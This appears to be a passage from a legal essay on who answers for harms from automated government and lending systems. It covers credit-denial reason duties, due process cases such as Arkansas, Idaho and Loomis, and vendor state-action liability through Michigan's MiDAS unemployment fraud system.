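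Advocacy groups take this further in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies cannot protect the public from systems they do not fully understand, so the lack of understanding is part of the wrong. They also allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control these systems. The two allegations are compatible, since a developer can know that its models sometimes misbehave without knowing what they will do next. In *Global-Tech*'s terms, a developer that knows of a substantial risk and unjustifiably takes it is reckless, even if it did not foresee the particular accident. The companies can still contest all of this, and neither suit relies on a finding that any of it is true.

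### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American credit law requires lenders to explain their decisions whether or not they understand their software. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give specific reasons when it refuses an application, closes an account or makes its terms worse. The lender cannot just tell the applicant that she did not reach a qualifying score.

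In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) considered lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for their credit decisions. Its circular, in the Federal Register (2022), said that a lender's failure to understand its own methods was "not a cognizable defense". A lender that could not give accurate reasons could not use the algorithm for such decisions. It also could not simply rely on a second program to explain the first, because these explanations are approximations and the lender has to be able to check that they are accurate.

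To meet this duty, a lender must name the main factors its system actually scored, but it does not have to say how or why they counted against the applicant. If the county agency were a lender, "unreported wages in April" would be a specific reason, and nobody would have to explain the misread date. The reason alone would let the recipient correct the mistake. Congress added the requirement in 1976 partly to allow such corrections, and also to discourage discrimination and help people improve their credit.

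The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on whether lenders that use AI can rely on the reasons printed on sample forms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The National Consumer Law Center's summary of the withdrawal notice (CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025) attributes the decision to a general policy against issuing guidance, and says that the bureau did not question the documents' conclusions. In the notice, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

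The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circular only interpreted them and stated that it imposed no legal requirements of its own. The bureau has since amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. One removes disparate impact claims, which rely on a practice's unequal effects and need no proof of intent. An applicant still has a right to an explanation but can no longer use it to support a disparate impact claim under that regulation.

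State attorneys general and other regulators can still enforce a lender's duty to give specific reasons. Lenders also risk private lawsuits. Diane Thompson, deputy director of the National Consumer Law Center, says in the centre's *New NCLC Article Analyzes Impact of the CFPB's Withdrawal* that consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn guidance for its reasoning. A lender's lawyers would presumably reply that the bureau no longer relies on it, but they would still have to explain how a lender can give specific reasons that it does not know.

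## Claims against the government agency that used the system

A government agency has a duty much like the lender's under the US Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts count a benefit as property if a statute promises it to everyone who qualifies. So the county has to explain its decision to the recipient and give her a chance to respond, even if it doesn't understand the software.

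### The steps of a due process claim

The claimant has to show that she has a protected interest in liberty or property and that the government deprived her of it without adequate procedure. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit applied this test to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. People already receiving a benefit can usually show a protected interest easily, so most of these lawsuits are about procedure.

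Adequate procedure requires the agency to tell the recipient what it is about to do and why, because the right to be heard "has little reality or worth unless one is informed", a phrase the Eighth Circuit quoted. She must then have a real chance to contest the decision before someone who can change it. Under Medicaid rules, an agency must give at least ten days' notice of a cut. If the recipient appeals in time, the agency must keep her benefits in place until the hearing is over.

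To decide how much procedure the Constitution requires, courts weigh three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. The Court let the government stop George Eldridge's disability benefits before an oral hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the evidence was mostly medical reports. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before a state stopped welfare payments, since the recipients might have nothing else to live on.

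The county's fraud score does badly on all three factors. Each recipient stands to lose $2,500 that she probably needs for rent and food, and two in five flags are wrong. Opening a file to check a flag costs $10 and prevents an average wrongful loss of $1,000. Judges rarely do this calculation so literally, but the county would struggle to argue that the check is too expensive.

An agency that does not understand its system cannot give reasons in a notice, and if it never counted the system's mistakes, it cannot show that they are rare. The recipient lacks an explanation whether the software was inscrutable or the agency never asked how it worked. Pleading ignorance would defeat a claim that requires knowledge, but in a due process claim it comes close to admitting the violation. However, the Constitution mostly guarantees procedure, so an agency that learns to explain a harsh benefit cut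 can often make it again.

### Arkansas: care hours set by algorithm

For about 17 years, nurses used their own judgment to set the hours of home care that disabled Medicaid recipients received from the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS), according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. In January 2016, DHS switched to an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with bathing and using the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The assessor who entered her answers into a laptop could not explain the change, Crawford and Schultz report, and the state would not help when Dobbs complained. Only a lawsuit and a close reading of the code revealed that the system misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy.

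Dobbs was one of many participants who lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) puts the share at 47 percent. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had advanced dementia and a feeding tube, dropped from 46 hours to 35, and Legal Aid sued the department's director on her behalf in federal court. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) recounts from the October 2016 transcript that agency officials admitted they did not know how the system worked. The algorithm's creators and the software vendors could not or would not explain it either.

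Five days later the judge ruled that the notices were inadequate. He ordered DHS to tell people in plain words why it was reducing their benefits, with specific references to the method and to their health.

*Ledgerwood*, the better-known Arkansas case, was decided under a different rule. Seven recipients sued DHS in state court in January 2017 because its public notice of the new regulations had not mentioned the algorithm. They said the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. DHS replied that its notice was adequate and that recipients had known about the change anyway. The trial judge temporarily stopped the cuts for the seven, and the state's supreme court upheld that order in November 2017. Some of them had gone without food or remained in soiled clothing, harm that money could not compensate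 for. In May 2018 the judge extended the ban to everyone in the state until DHS adopted the method through proper rulemaking, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

According to Chief Justice Kemp's dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), three days after a court banned the algorithm, the Arkansas Department of Human Services (DHS) took an emergency rule containing the same algorithm to state legislators. The official who signed the justification cited imminent danger to public health. She later testified that she knew of no facts showing such a danger, and of nobody at DHS who did. The trial judge called it a manufactured emergency and held the agency in contempt.

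Kemp would have upheld that finding, but the majority reversed it. They reasoned that the order had banned the algorithm only until DHS adopted it properly, and that an emergency rule approved by legislators met that condition. By then DHS had also adopted a permanent rule and the judge had lifted the ban. Because the recipients had won on rulemaking procedure, their victory delayed the algorithm's use but did not permanently prevent it.

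### Idaho: the unreliable budget tool

Idaho's health department built its own software for setting disabled people's care budgets, so it could not say that a vendor had kept the formula from it. The formula only added and subtracted amounts, and a clerk with the spreadsheet could have explained each step. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), the software calculated one woman's budget for 2011 to 2012 by starting with $24,476.75, subtracting $3,190.68 for her age, adding $8,881.87 for her living situation and making further adjustments. But people could not work out from the notices why their budgets had fallen, and in 2012 they sued the department, its director and its Medicaid administrator.

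The lawsuit showed how little the department had checked. It started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, about a fifth, to build the tool because the rest were wrong or incomplete. One discarded record showed a budget of $24 million. The department knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not. Its own programme manager estimated that about 15 percent of participants, or 540 of roughly 3,600, might need more than the tool gave them, but the department had never counted them. The department argued that the average participant spent less than the tool allowed, and the judge replied that an average did not help the hundreds whose budgets were too small.

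Human reviewers had once caught many of these mistakes. Before the department abolished their review, 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered went up. This was probably not the tool's overall error rate, since people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask for a review. Once the review ended, the officers who heard appeals over care plans could send a decision back but could not change a budget.

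In March 2016 the judge ruled that both the notices and the tool violated due process, the tool because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily. Crawford and Schultz note that the department had also made appeals harder by withholding a private company's scoring manual. The ruling on the tool goes further than the Arkansas notice order, because the department could not fix the violation by writing a better letter. In a settlement, the department agreed to build a replacement tool and let participants copy their own scoring information, among other terms described in Holland & Hart's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

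### Houston's teachers and Tennessee's patients

Due process protects some public jobs as well as benefits. The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by comparing their students' results with statewide statistics. The teachers' union sued the district. SAS at first refused to let the teachers' experts see the system. It eventually gave access to one expert, who had to work in a SAS office on a SAS laptop and could take notes only with pen and paper.

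The district acknowledged that scores could be wrong. But it had told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because that would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's score. In 2017 the court found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" and let their due process claim go to trial. The judge did not make SAS reveal its code. He reasoned that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the agency has to give up the policy, but the vendor can keep its secret. SAS's secrecy had weakened the district's defense, and the district soon settled and stopped using the software.

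The problem in Tennessee was mostly bad data. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, checks eligibility with a system that Deloitte and other contractors built for more than $400 million. In 2020, 35 adults and children sued the programme's director, and a federal judge ruled for them in *A.M.C. v. Smith* in August 2024. He found that the system often failed to load the right information and put people in the wrong households, and that the state had violated due process as well as Medicaid and disability law. He wrote that people entitled to coverage should not need "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering" to get it. Pleading technical ignorance would have done little to help the state, because a person can see that a child is in the wrong household without understanding the code.

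### State v. Loomis: a secret score with warnings

The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more lenient view of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. He received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

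Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, and lawyers for both sides had few answers when the justices asked how the program worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding was a significant problem. The court still upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his scores, and the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

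The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any presentence report that includes the scores to warn that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

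Idaho lost and Wisconsin won, although Idaho's formula was far easier to explain than COMPAS. The main difference was how much weight the score carried. In Idaho the software's figure became the budget unless someone changed it, while in Wisconsin a judge formally made the decision and gave other reasons for it. An agency could try to copy Wisconsin by having a caseworker sign off on every score, but that would help a recipient only if the caseworker opened the file, which is hard for a court to verify. Warning judges that a method is secret is also a weak safeguard, because they still do not know how far to discount its result.

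Other judges have been stricter. In a juvenile case that Crawford and Schultz describe, a judge in Washington, D.C., refused to admit a long-used violence risk assessment because it had not been properly validated.

### How human decision-making compares

In *The Automated State*, Engstrom (2024) thinks that critics hold software to a standard that governments have never met. He points out that public law has never required anything close to full transparency, and that for every serious failure of automation there will be a case in which it makes decisions more accurate or more equal. He also warns that more procedure can paralyse an already cautious government, and that well-funded interests are better than poor people at exploiting it.

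Evidence from Arkansas gives him some support. A nurse's discretion is not transparent, and two nurses might give the same person different numbers of hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email in which a federal official told the state that the national Medicaid agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Because the courts decided the Arkansas cases on the issue of notice, they did not have to decide whether the nurses had been more accurate than the algorithm.

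But Dobbs could have asked a nurse why her care hours had changed and disputed the answer. A nurse's mistakes also affect only her own patients, while a mistake in the code for cerebral palsy affects everyone with the condition, though correcting it also helps all of them. Engstrom's objection is therefore strongest against demands to publish every line of code. It is much weaker against the Arkansas notice order, which required specific reasons in plain words. A caseworker who stopped someone's benefits by hand would also have to give such reasons.

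Engstrom also observes that individual appeals do little to fix system-wide faults. The Idaho lawsuit was more effective because it was a class action, so the order covered everyone in the programme, including people who would never have appealed.

### Who gets paid

These lawsuits changed what agencies did next, but they rarely paid people for what they had already lost.

| Case | Who was sued | Supplier left out of the suit | Money for past losses |
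|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2016 algorithm | DHS and its director | The algorithm's authors and software vendors | Left unresolved, according to Crawford and Schultz |
| Arkansas, 2019 system | Six DHS officials | Optum, which employed the assessors | $120,000 to each of three people |
| Idaho | The health department and two officials | The publisher of the scoring manual | None awarded in the 2016 ruling |
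| Houston | The school district | SAS | None awarded in the 2017 ruling |
| Tennessee | The Medicaid director | Deloitte | None; the plaintiffs sought changes to the programme |

Constitutional immunity explains much of the last column. A federal court generally cannot make a state pay damages, but it can order state officials to obey the law in the future. In August 2025 the Eighth Circuit rejected a Nebraska woman's claim over a defective Medicaid notice because she had not alleged an ongoing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. The Arkansas plaintiffs in *Elder* had met this requirement because DHS reassessed people every year and could repeat the harm.

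Plaintiffs can also get money, as they did in *Elder*. After DHS introduced another assessment system in 2019, it ended Ginger Elder's care and cut two other people's hours by roughly 30 percent. All three immediately appealed and asked to keep their benefits. DHS made the cuts anyway, which it later called a mistake, and took two or three months to reverse them. The three sued DHS officials personally, and in 2023 the state settled for $460,000, including $100,000 for Legal Aid, as Albarado (2023) reports in *Disabled Arkansans obtain settlement, program improvements in lawsuit against DHS officials*.

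Officials have only qualified immunity, which they lose if they violate a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. The Eighth Circuit saw no fundamental difference between the new notices and those in the 2016 Jacobs case. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) also reports that the organisation had warned DHS at least 18 times about its practice of cutting care during appeals. Knowledge therefore matters again when a recipient seeks damages, but the test is whether the official should have known the law, which does not depend on understanding any software.

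Senior officials are not vicariously liable for their staff in these cases. Each plaintiff has to show how each official was involved in the violation, for instance by helping to create the policy or failing to supervise the people who applied it. The court in *Elder* had only allegations before it, and the case settled before anyone had to prove them. Three people received compensation in a programme with about 11,000 participants.

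The invented county is easier to sue for damages than a state, because counties generally do not share the states' immunity. Since *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), they can owe damages when their own policy causes a constitutional violation, though some courts make an exception for a county that is carrying out a state's instructions. Even where that exception does not apply, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a person who would have lost the benefit anyway gets only a token sum for the missing procedure. The 800 innocent recipients could therefore claim their $2,500 each, while the other 1,200 might get a dollar each.

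Legal fees are easier to recover, and the rule that allows this is a large part of why these cases exist. The Idaho judge awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 in 2016, including payment for their work on how the budget tool operated.

### The supplier outside the courtroom

A court is limited in what it can fix when the supplier is not a party to the case, as Idaho shows. To replace its condemned tool, the department chose an assessment from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities. In 2021 the plaintiffs asked for the user's manual, which the department was willing to share, but the association refused. A magistrate judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from participants through the whole process, including appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023). The association then stopped working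 with Idaho, and the department had to start again.

The department told the court that it was caught in the middle. The plaintiffs replied that it had gambled on a secret assessment, and they have a point, since Idaho had already lost a case partly over a manual that people could not see. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho credited the department with serious efforts but held it in contempt for missing its June 2022 deadline without taking every reasonable step. The court also ordered it to pay a year of the plaintiffs' monitoring costs. In September 2025, more than nine years after the original ruling, Idaho was still choosing a tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). The contempt order did not require anything of the association, and the Houston and Tennessee rulings did not hold SAS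 or Deloitte responsible for their parts. Crawford and Schultz want courts to apply the Constitution directly to such vendors.

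## Holding vendors to constitutional duties: the state action doctrine and Michigan's fraud system

The US Constitution restrains governments, so a company that sells a state a faulty fraud score violates someone's right to due process only if a court treats the company's conduct as the government's. A federal civil rights statute, section 1983, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting "under color of" state law, and the state action doctrine determines when a private party is acting that way. In the county example, the recipient could use section 1983 to sue the integrator over the explanation she never received. She would not have to prove that the software was a defective product or get around the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss.

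### Three tests for treating a company as the state

Under the public function test, a private party is a state actor if it does something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. The most useful case for plaintiffs is *West v. Atkins* (1988), about a private doctor who treated inmates under contract with a North Carolina prison. The state had a constitutional duty to treat its prisoners and had handed that work to the doctor, so the Supreme Court held that he acted for the state. Crawford and Schultz argue that although many doctors treat injuries, the function was exclusive because the prisoner could not go to any of them. They add that it did not matter that the doctor wasn't a public employee, because the Court looked at the job he did.

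Under the compulsion test, a private party's act counts as state action if the state forced it, or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Medicaid patients in New York objected when nursing homes decided to move them to cheaper care. Doctors assessed each patient on a form the state had designed. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the form left the decision to the doctors.

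A private party meets the joint participation test if it and the government are so entwined that they acted together. In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), the Court held that a private association that regulated school sports was a state actor. Most of its members were public schools, whose officials did nearly all of its work.

Judges choose among these tests according to the facts, and no single fact is decisive. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Court's state action decisions had "not been a model of consistency". A vendor signing a contract therefore can't be sure whether the Constitution will apply to its work.

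### The argument for reaching AI vendors

Crawford and Schultz argue that a vendor should count as a state actor if its system supplies "the core logic, justification, or action" behind a constitutional harm. They contrast such systems with operating systems, word processors and web browsers, which help officials work without directing their decisions. Unlike a company that sells the prison a scalpel or an X-ray machine, a fraud-scoring company resembles the prison doctor, who used his own judgment about treatment.

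In the county example, the integrator falls on the doctor's side of the line because it wrote the rule that turns a mismatched date into a fraud score. The developer falls on the other side because it sold a document reader that any business might use, and Crawford and Schultz exempt general-purpose software, even general-purpose AI. But suppose the county drops the integrator and asks a general-purpose model directly whether each file looks fraudulent. The model's developer then falls on both sides, because the model supplies the logic and the justification but is still a general-purpose product. This problem was less pressing in 2019 than it is today.

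Their case for extending the doctrine is strongest where no other legal route holds the vendor accountable. As Idaho's dispute over the scoring manual showed, a court can do little about a company that isn't a party to the lawsuit. Making the vendor a party would require it to hand over evidence about how its system works, and judges can already issue protective orders to keep trade secrets confidential. Crawford and Schultz accept that their argument would weaken if regulators or ordinary lawsuits could hold vendors accountable. They also acknowledge that the Supreme Court has never made such an accountability gap an explicit part of its test, so a judge could agree that the gap exists and still rule for the vendor.

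However, they overstate the agencies' innocence. They describe the state in Arkansas and Idaho as "merely a shell" for unconstitutional activity that others designed, but Idaho's health department built its own budget tool.

### Cable channels, a private school and the agency's final say

The Supreme Court narrowed the public function test in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system. Two producers said it had restricted their access because they criticised it. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment did not bind the nonprofit, because governments have never been the only ones to provide a place for other people's speech. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion listed other services that fail the test, including running nursing homes and administering insurance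 payments. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that when a government takes on a constitutional responsibility and then contracts it out, the Constitution should bind the contractor too.

*Halleck* is a serious obstacle for Crawford and Schultz, since deciding benefit claims looks a lot like administering insurance payments. But the majority preserved *West* in a footnote, recognizing that a company may be a state actor when the government has outsourced one of its constitutional obligations to it. A state that offers unemployment benefits owes people notice and a hearing, and a vendor that writes the notices and automates the decision has arguably taken over that obligation. This is a better argument than calling fraud detection a traditional function of government, though it depends on how a judge describes the vendor's job.

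Vendors also rely on *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), in which a private school for children with special needs, funded almost entirely with public money, fired several employees. The Supreme Court held that even total dependence on public contracts does not make a company a state actor, and the state had played no part in the firings. This protects a software company that makes an internal decision such as firing a programmer, but the state buys a fraud score to use on other people.

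A vendor's most natural defence is that the agency still decides. Crawford and Schultz partly accept this for criminal risk scores, because judges are free to ignore them. But the agency's role does not rule out the vendor being a state actor too. The patients in *Blum* and the teachers in *Rendell-Baker* were challenging private decisions and had to show that these were really the state's. When a county stops someone's benefits, the government has clearly acted, so the only dispute is whether the vendor took part. In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil*, decided the same day as *Blum* and *Rendell-Baker*, a creditor had a court clerk and a sheriff seize a debtor's property before any hearing. The Court held that the creditor was a state actor even though officials carried out the seizure.

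That leaves open how much a vendor has to do to count as a state actor. A company that only delivers a program is in a different position from one whose staff spend years inside the agency, as the staff of the companies behind Michigan's unemployment system did.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency wanted software that would process as many claims as possible without staff. Around 2010 it hired CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, which helped write the specification and later managed the project. In August 2011 the state hired FAST Enterprises, a Colorado software company, to adapt its off-the-shelf program for the agency, which made FAST both developer and integrator. SAS Institute, the company behind Houston's teacher ratings, agreed in December 2012 to supply additional fraud-detection software. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System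 (MiDAS) went live in October 2013. It cost $47 million, according to Crawford and Schultz.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, December 2020) described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system ran on what the agency called logic trees, fixed rules that led from a fact to a finding.

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and her reported wages. The wage data was quarterly, so MiDAS divided each total by 13 to get a weekly figure. Judge Alice Batchelder illustrates the problem with this averaging in her dissent in the 2023 appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). Someone who drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March would appear to have earned $100 in every week of the quarter, including the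 weeks when she had no job.

MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire that did not mention fraud. The first question was whether she had intentionally given false information, and the second was why she believed she was entitled to benefits. Answering "no" to the first had no effect. For the second, she had to choose from eight answers, none of which was that she had met the conditions for benefits. Choosing "I needed the money", or that someone else had filed or certified the claim, led to a finding of fraud. Four answers about misunderstandings led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took her out of the automated process.

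If she did not answer in time, usually within ten days, MiDAS also found fraud. According to the US Department of Labor, most automatic fraud findings came about this way. Silence was a poor sign of guilt, because MiDAS searched six years of claims and sent its questions to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way of assessing. Staff sometimes made the finding instead, but they used the same logic trees, so a human decision did not mean that anyone had weighed the evidence.

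The penalty could be four times the benefits, with interest of 1 percent a month on the whole debt. In Batchelder's example, $400 of benefits becomes a debt of $3,232 after four years. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the lawsuit, owed $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. She said she discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. If people didn't pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages.

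The state's Auditor General found that the agency had left unanswered more than 90 percent of calls to the number on the notices, including the last 50,000 before the audit.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

The most widely repeated figure is a 93 percent error rate. Crawford and Schultz report it for more than 22,000 fraud findings, and Batchelder gives the exact number as 22,427, which implies about 20,900 false findings. A federal appeals court relied on the rate in 2019 and attributed it to the Auditor General.

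In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, March 2021), the trial judge noted that the state had never produced the August 2015 audit report that the plaintiffs cited for the error rate. Their lawyers had conceded that they took the figure from news articles. The judge did have the Auditor General's April 2016 report, which concluded that the agency needed to tell people the facts behind its accusations, a finding that does not depend on any error rate.

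The state gave evidence that MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings, and the plaintiffs argued that at least half of these, or 33,870, were wrong. That is a lower error rate than 93 percent but a larger number of mistakes. The 67,740 findings seem to include cases in which staff did part of the work, while the 22,427 were automatic findings selected for review.

A fraud finding could also be wrong even if the claimant had received money she was not entitled to. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, agreed that she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. A review that found no fraud in her case would not show that she owed nothing. It is safe to say that MiDAS produced tens of thousands of fraud findings and that a large share were false, but the 93 percent figure should not be treated as an audited result for the whole system.

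### What the officials and contractors said they controlled

Everyone involved gave a reason why the fault lay elsewhere. The table compares their accounts with the evidence described in the December 2020 and March 2021 rulings.

| Party | Its account | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, agency director from April 2014 | She was unaware of any "issues" with MiDAS | She received updates every week or two, knew that silence could lead to a fraud finding, and appeared on the forms as the person who authorised them |
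| Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group | He advised against the fraud logic trees, and the agency ignored him | Draft forms passed through him on their way to the director, and he did not check whether certain forms were legally adequate |
| CSG, the adviser | It had no power over policy, the logic trees or legal compliance | It recommended averaging people's earnings and urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud |
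| FAST, the builder | It coded rules that the agency gave it | It had agreed to develop the templates for the questionnaires and notices |

Geskey's evidence is the most damaging to the agency because it shows that someone inside had seen the problem. He said he had repeatedly recommended basing fraud findings on real evidence, though it is unclear whether he told Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. When the Department of Labor warned the agency in September 2015 that software could not make fraud determinations, Geskey drafted Moffett-Massey's reply, which said that no federal rule prohibited this. By then she had turned off the automatic findings, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud in things like late filing.

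CSG advised the agency to say plainly on the questionnaire that the subject was fraud, and to have an examiner review MiDAS's recommendations. The agency did neither, so CSG can fairly say that its best advice was ignored. But CSG had also helped write the specification, which required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention", and the agency did follow CSG's advice to average earnings.

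FAST had the best claim to have followed instructions. Clayton Tierney, who ran the project for the agency, testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped word the forms. Crawford and Schultz's test is awkward to apply here because the core logic of MiDAS came largely from the agency and its adviser. FAST supplied the system that applied that logic to thousands of people, which one could call "action" rather than logic.

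### The 2018 ruling on the contractors

Cahoo and four others sued in March 2017. They could not get damages from the state in federal court, so they sued CSG, FAST, SAS and 19 people who worked for the companies or the agency. CSG and SAS disputed that they were state actors, but FAST did not.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2018), Judge David Lawson held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that both CSG and SAS were state actors. He agreed with CSG that a government contract alone does not make a company a state actor. But CSG's contract put it in charge of a project office that mixed its own staff with the state's, and made it responsible for "utilizing and mentoring" the state employees. SAS called itself an independent contractor that had merely provided software, but its contract also required it to test the system,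 correct defects and maintain the product, under the direction of the state's project managers.

Lawson relied mainly on joint participation. He wrote that the public function test played no role in the case, but then remarked that running unemployment benefits was a power traditionally reserved to the state. *Halleck*, decided the following year, makes that remark harder to defend, but his ruling doesn't depend on it.

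The ruling was also provisional, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. Lawson dismissed the claims against 12 individual employees of the companies because the complaint gave their job titles without saying what any of them had done. According to Crawford and Schultz, he also dismissed every state-law tort claim against CSG and SAS. That left constitutional claims as the only way to hold the two companies liable, and Crawford and Schultz want the state action doctrine to fill that gap.

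### "MiDAS did not create itself"

The agency's officials appealed first. They argued that the software, not the officials, had made the false findings, and that no earlier case had required officials to stop using a computer system because of reports that it performed badly.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments in 2019. "MiDAS did not create itself", it wrote, and the officials had enforced its decisions. The court said that requiring plaintiffs to find an earlier case about the same technology would be "a roadmap for evasion", because officials could violate people's rights with impunity by continually adopting new systems. It allowed one claim to continue, for denial of procedural due process.

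The appeals court's line about MiDAS described the officials, though people often quote it as if it were about software companies. Two years later, when FAST, the builder, argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued under section 1983, Lawson quoted the line with FAST's name in place of the officials'. The reasoning carries over easily enough, since FAST had more to do with creating MiDAS than the director did. But the Sixth Circuit has not itself held that a software vendor is liable for what its program does under a state's rules.

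### The 2021 rulings on causation and following orders

By December 2020 SAS was no longer a defendant, and CSG and FAST were arguing that they had not caused anyone's loss. A plaintiff has to show that she would not have been harmed without the defendant's conduct, and that the conduct was a proximate cause, meaning it was connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. Both companies said the agency's own decisions broke that connection.

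Lawson's March 2021 ruling depended on whether those decisions were foreseeable. He relied on a case in which a county probation department had recommended that a man attend Alcoholics Anonymous, whose meetings had religious content. A judge made the final decision, but judges naturally follow advice from a neutral expert, so the department could be liable for violating the man's religious freedom. Michigan had hired CSG because it knew it needed professional help, so it was foreseeable that the agency would adopt CSG's advice to average earnings and look harder for fraud.

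Under this reasoning, the vendor's defence that the agency makes the decisions works against the vendor. The less an agency understands, the more predictably it will follow an expert vendor's suggestions, and the more easily a claimant can connect the vendor to the result. As in negligence, this exposes the county's integrator to liability more than the developer of the document reader.

Lawson distinguished an earlier Michigan case, *Lucas v. Ulliance*, in which a contractor reported health workers who had broken the rules of a monitoring programme and the state suspended their licences without a hearing. That contractor had only passed on information its contract required it to report. A vendor that supplies data without shaping the decision would have a similar argument.

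He found FAST's case on causation stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had helped build a system that gave people hardly any chance to respond, and it had told the state that its product would comply with the law. He left the question to a jury.

Lawson also thought that monitoring the system's performance should have alerted CSG to the danger, which is close to constructive knowledge. The firm monitored the system closely enough to measure its costs and benefits, so it could not easily claim that nobody had examined how it performed.

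FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Private parties who violate constitutional rights can sometimes use a good-faith defence. Lawson explained that this defence protects people who relied on the law as it stood, such as a union that collected fees under a Supreme Court precedent that the Court later overruled. FAST could not point to any such change in the law. Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and MiDAS was not a representative. The rights to notice and a hearing were also decades old.

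FAST's remaining argument was that the state had told it what to do. Lawson replied that courts have had little respect for "just following orders" since the Second World War. Proving that the state controlled its work may therefore not excuse a vendor, and under the compulsion test it helps the plaintiff show that the vendor was a state actor, which is one part of her case.

One example in the ruling, *Clement v. City of Glendale*, might help a more distant supplier. The police in that case had a car towed without notifying its owner. The towing company had a good-faith defence because the police were responsible for giving notice and the company could not have seen that they hadn't. The developer in the county example could make a similar argument, since it never sees the letters that the county sends. That argument was not open to FAST, because it had agreed to produce the templates.

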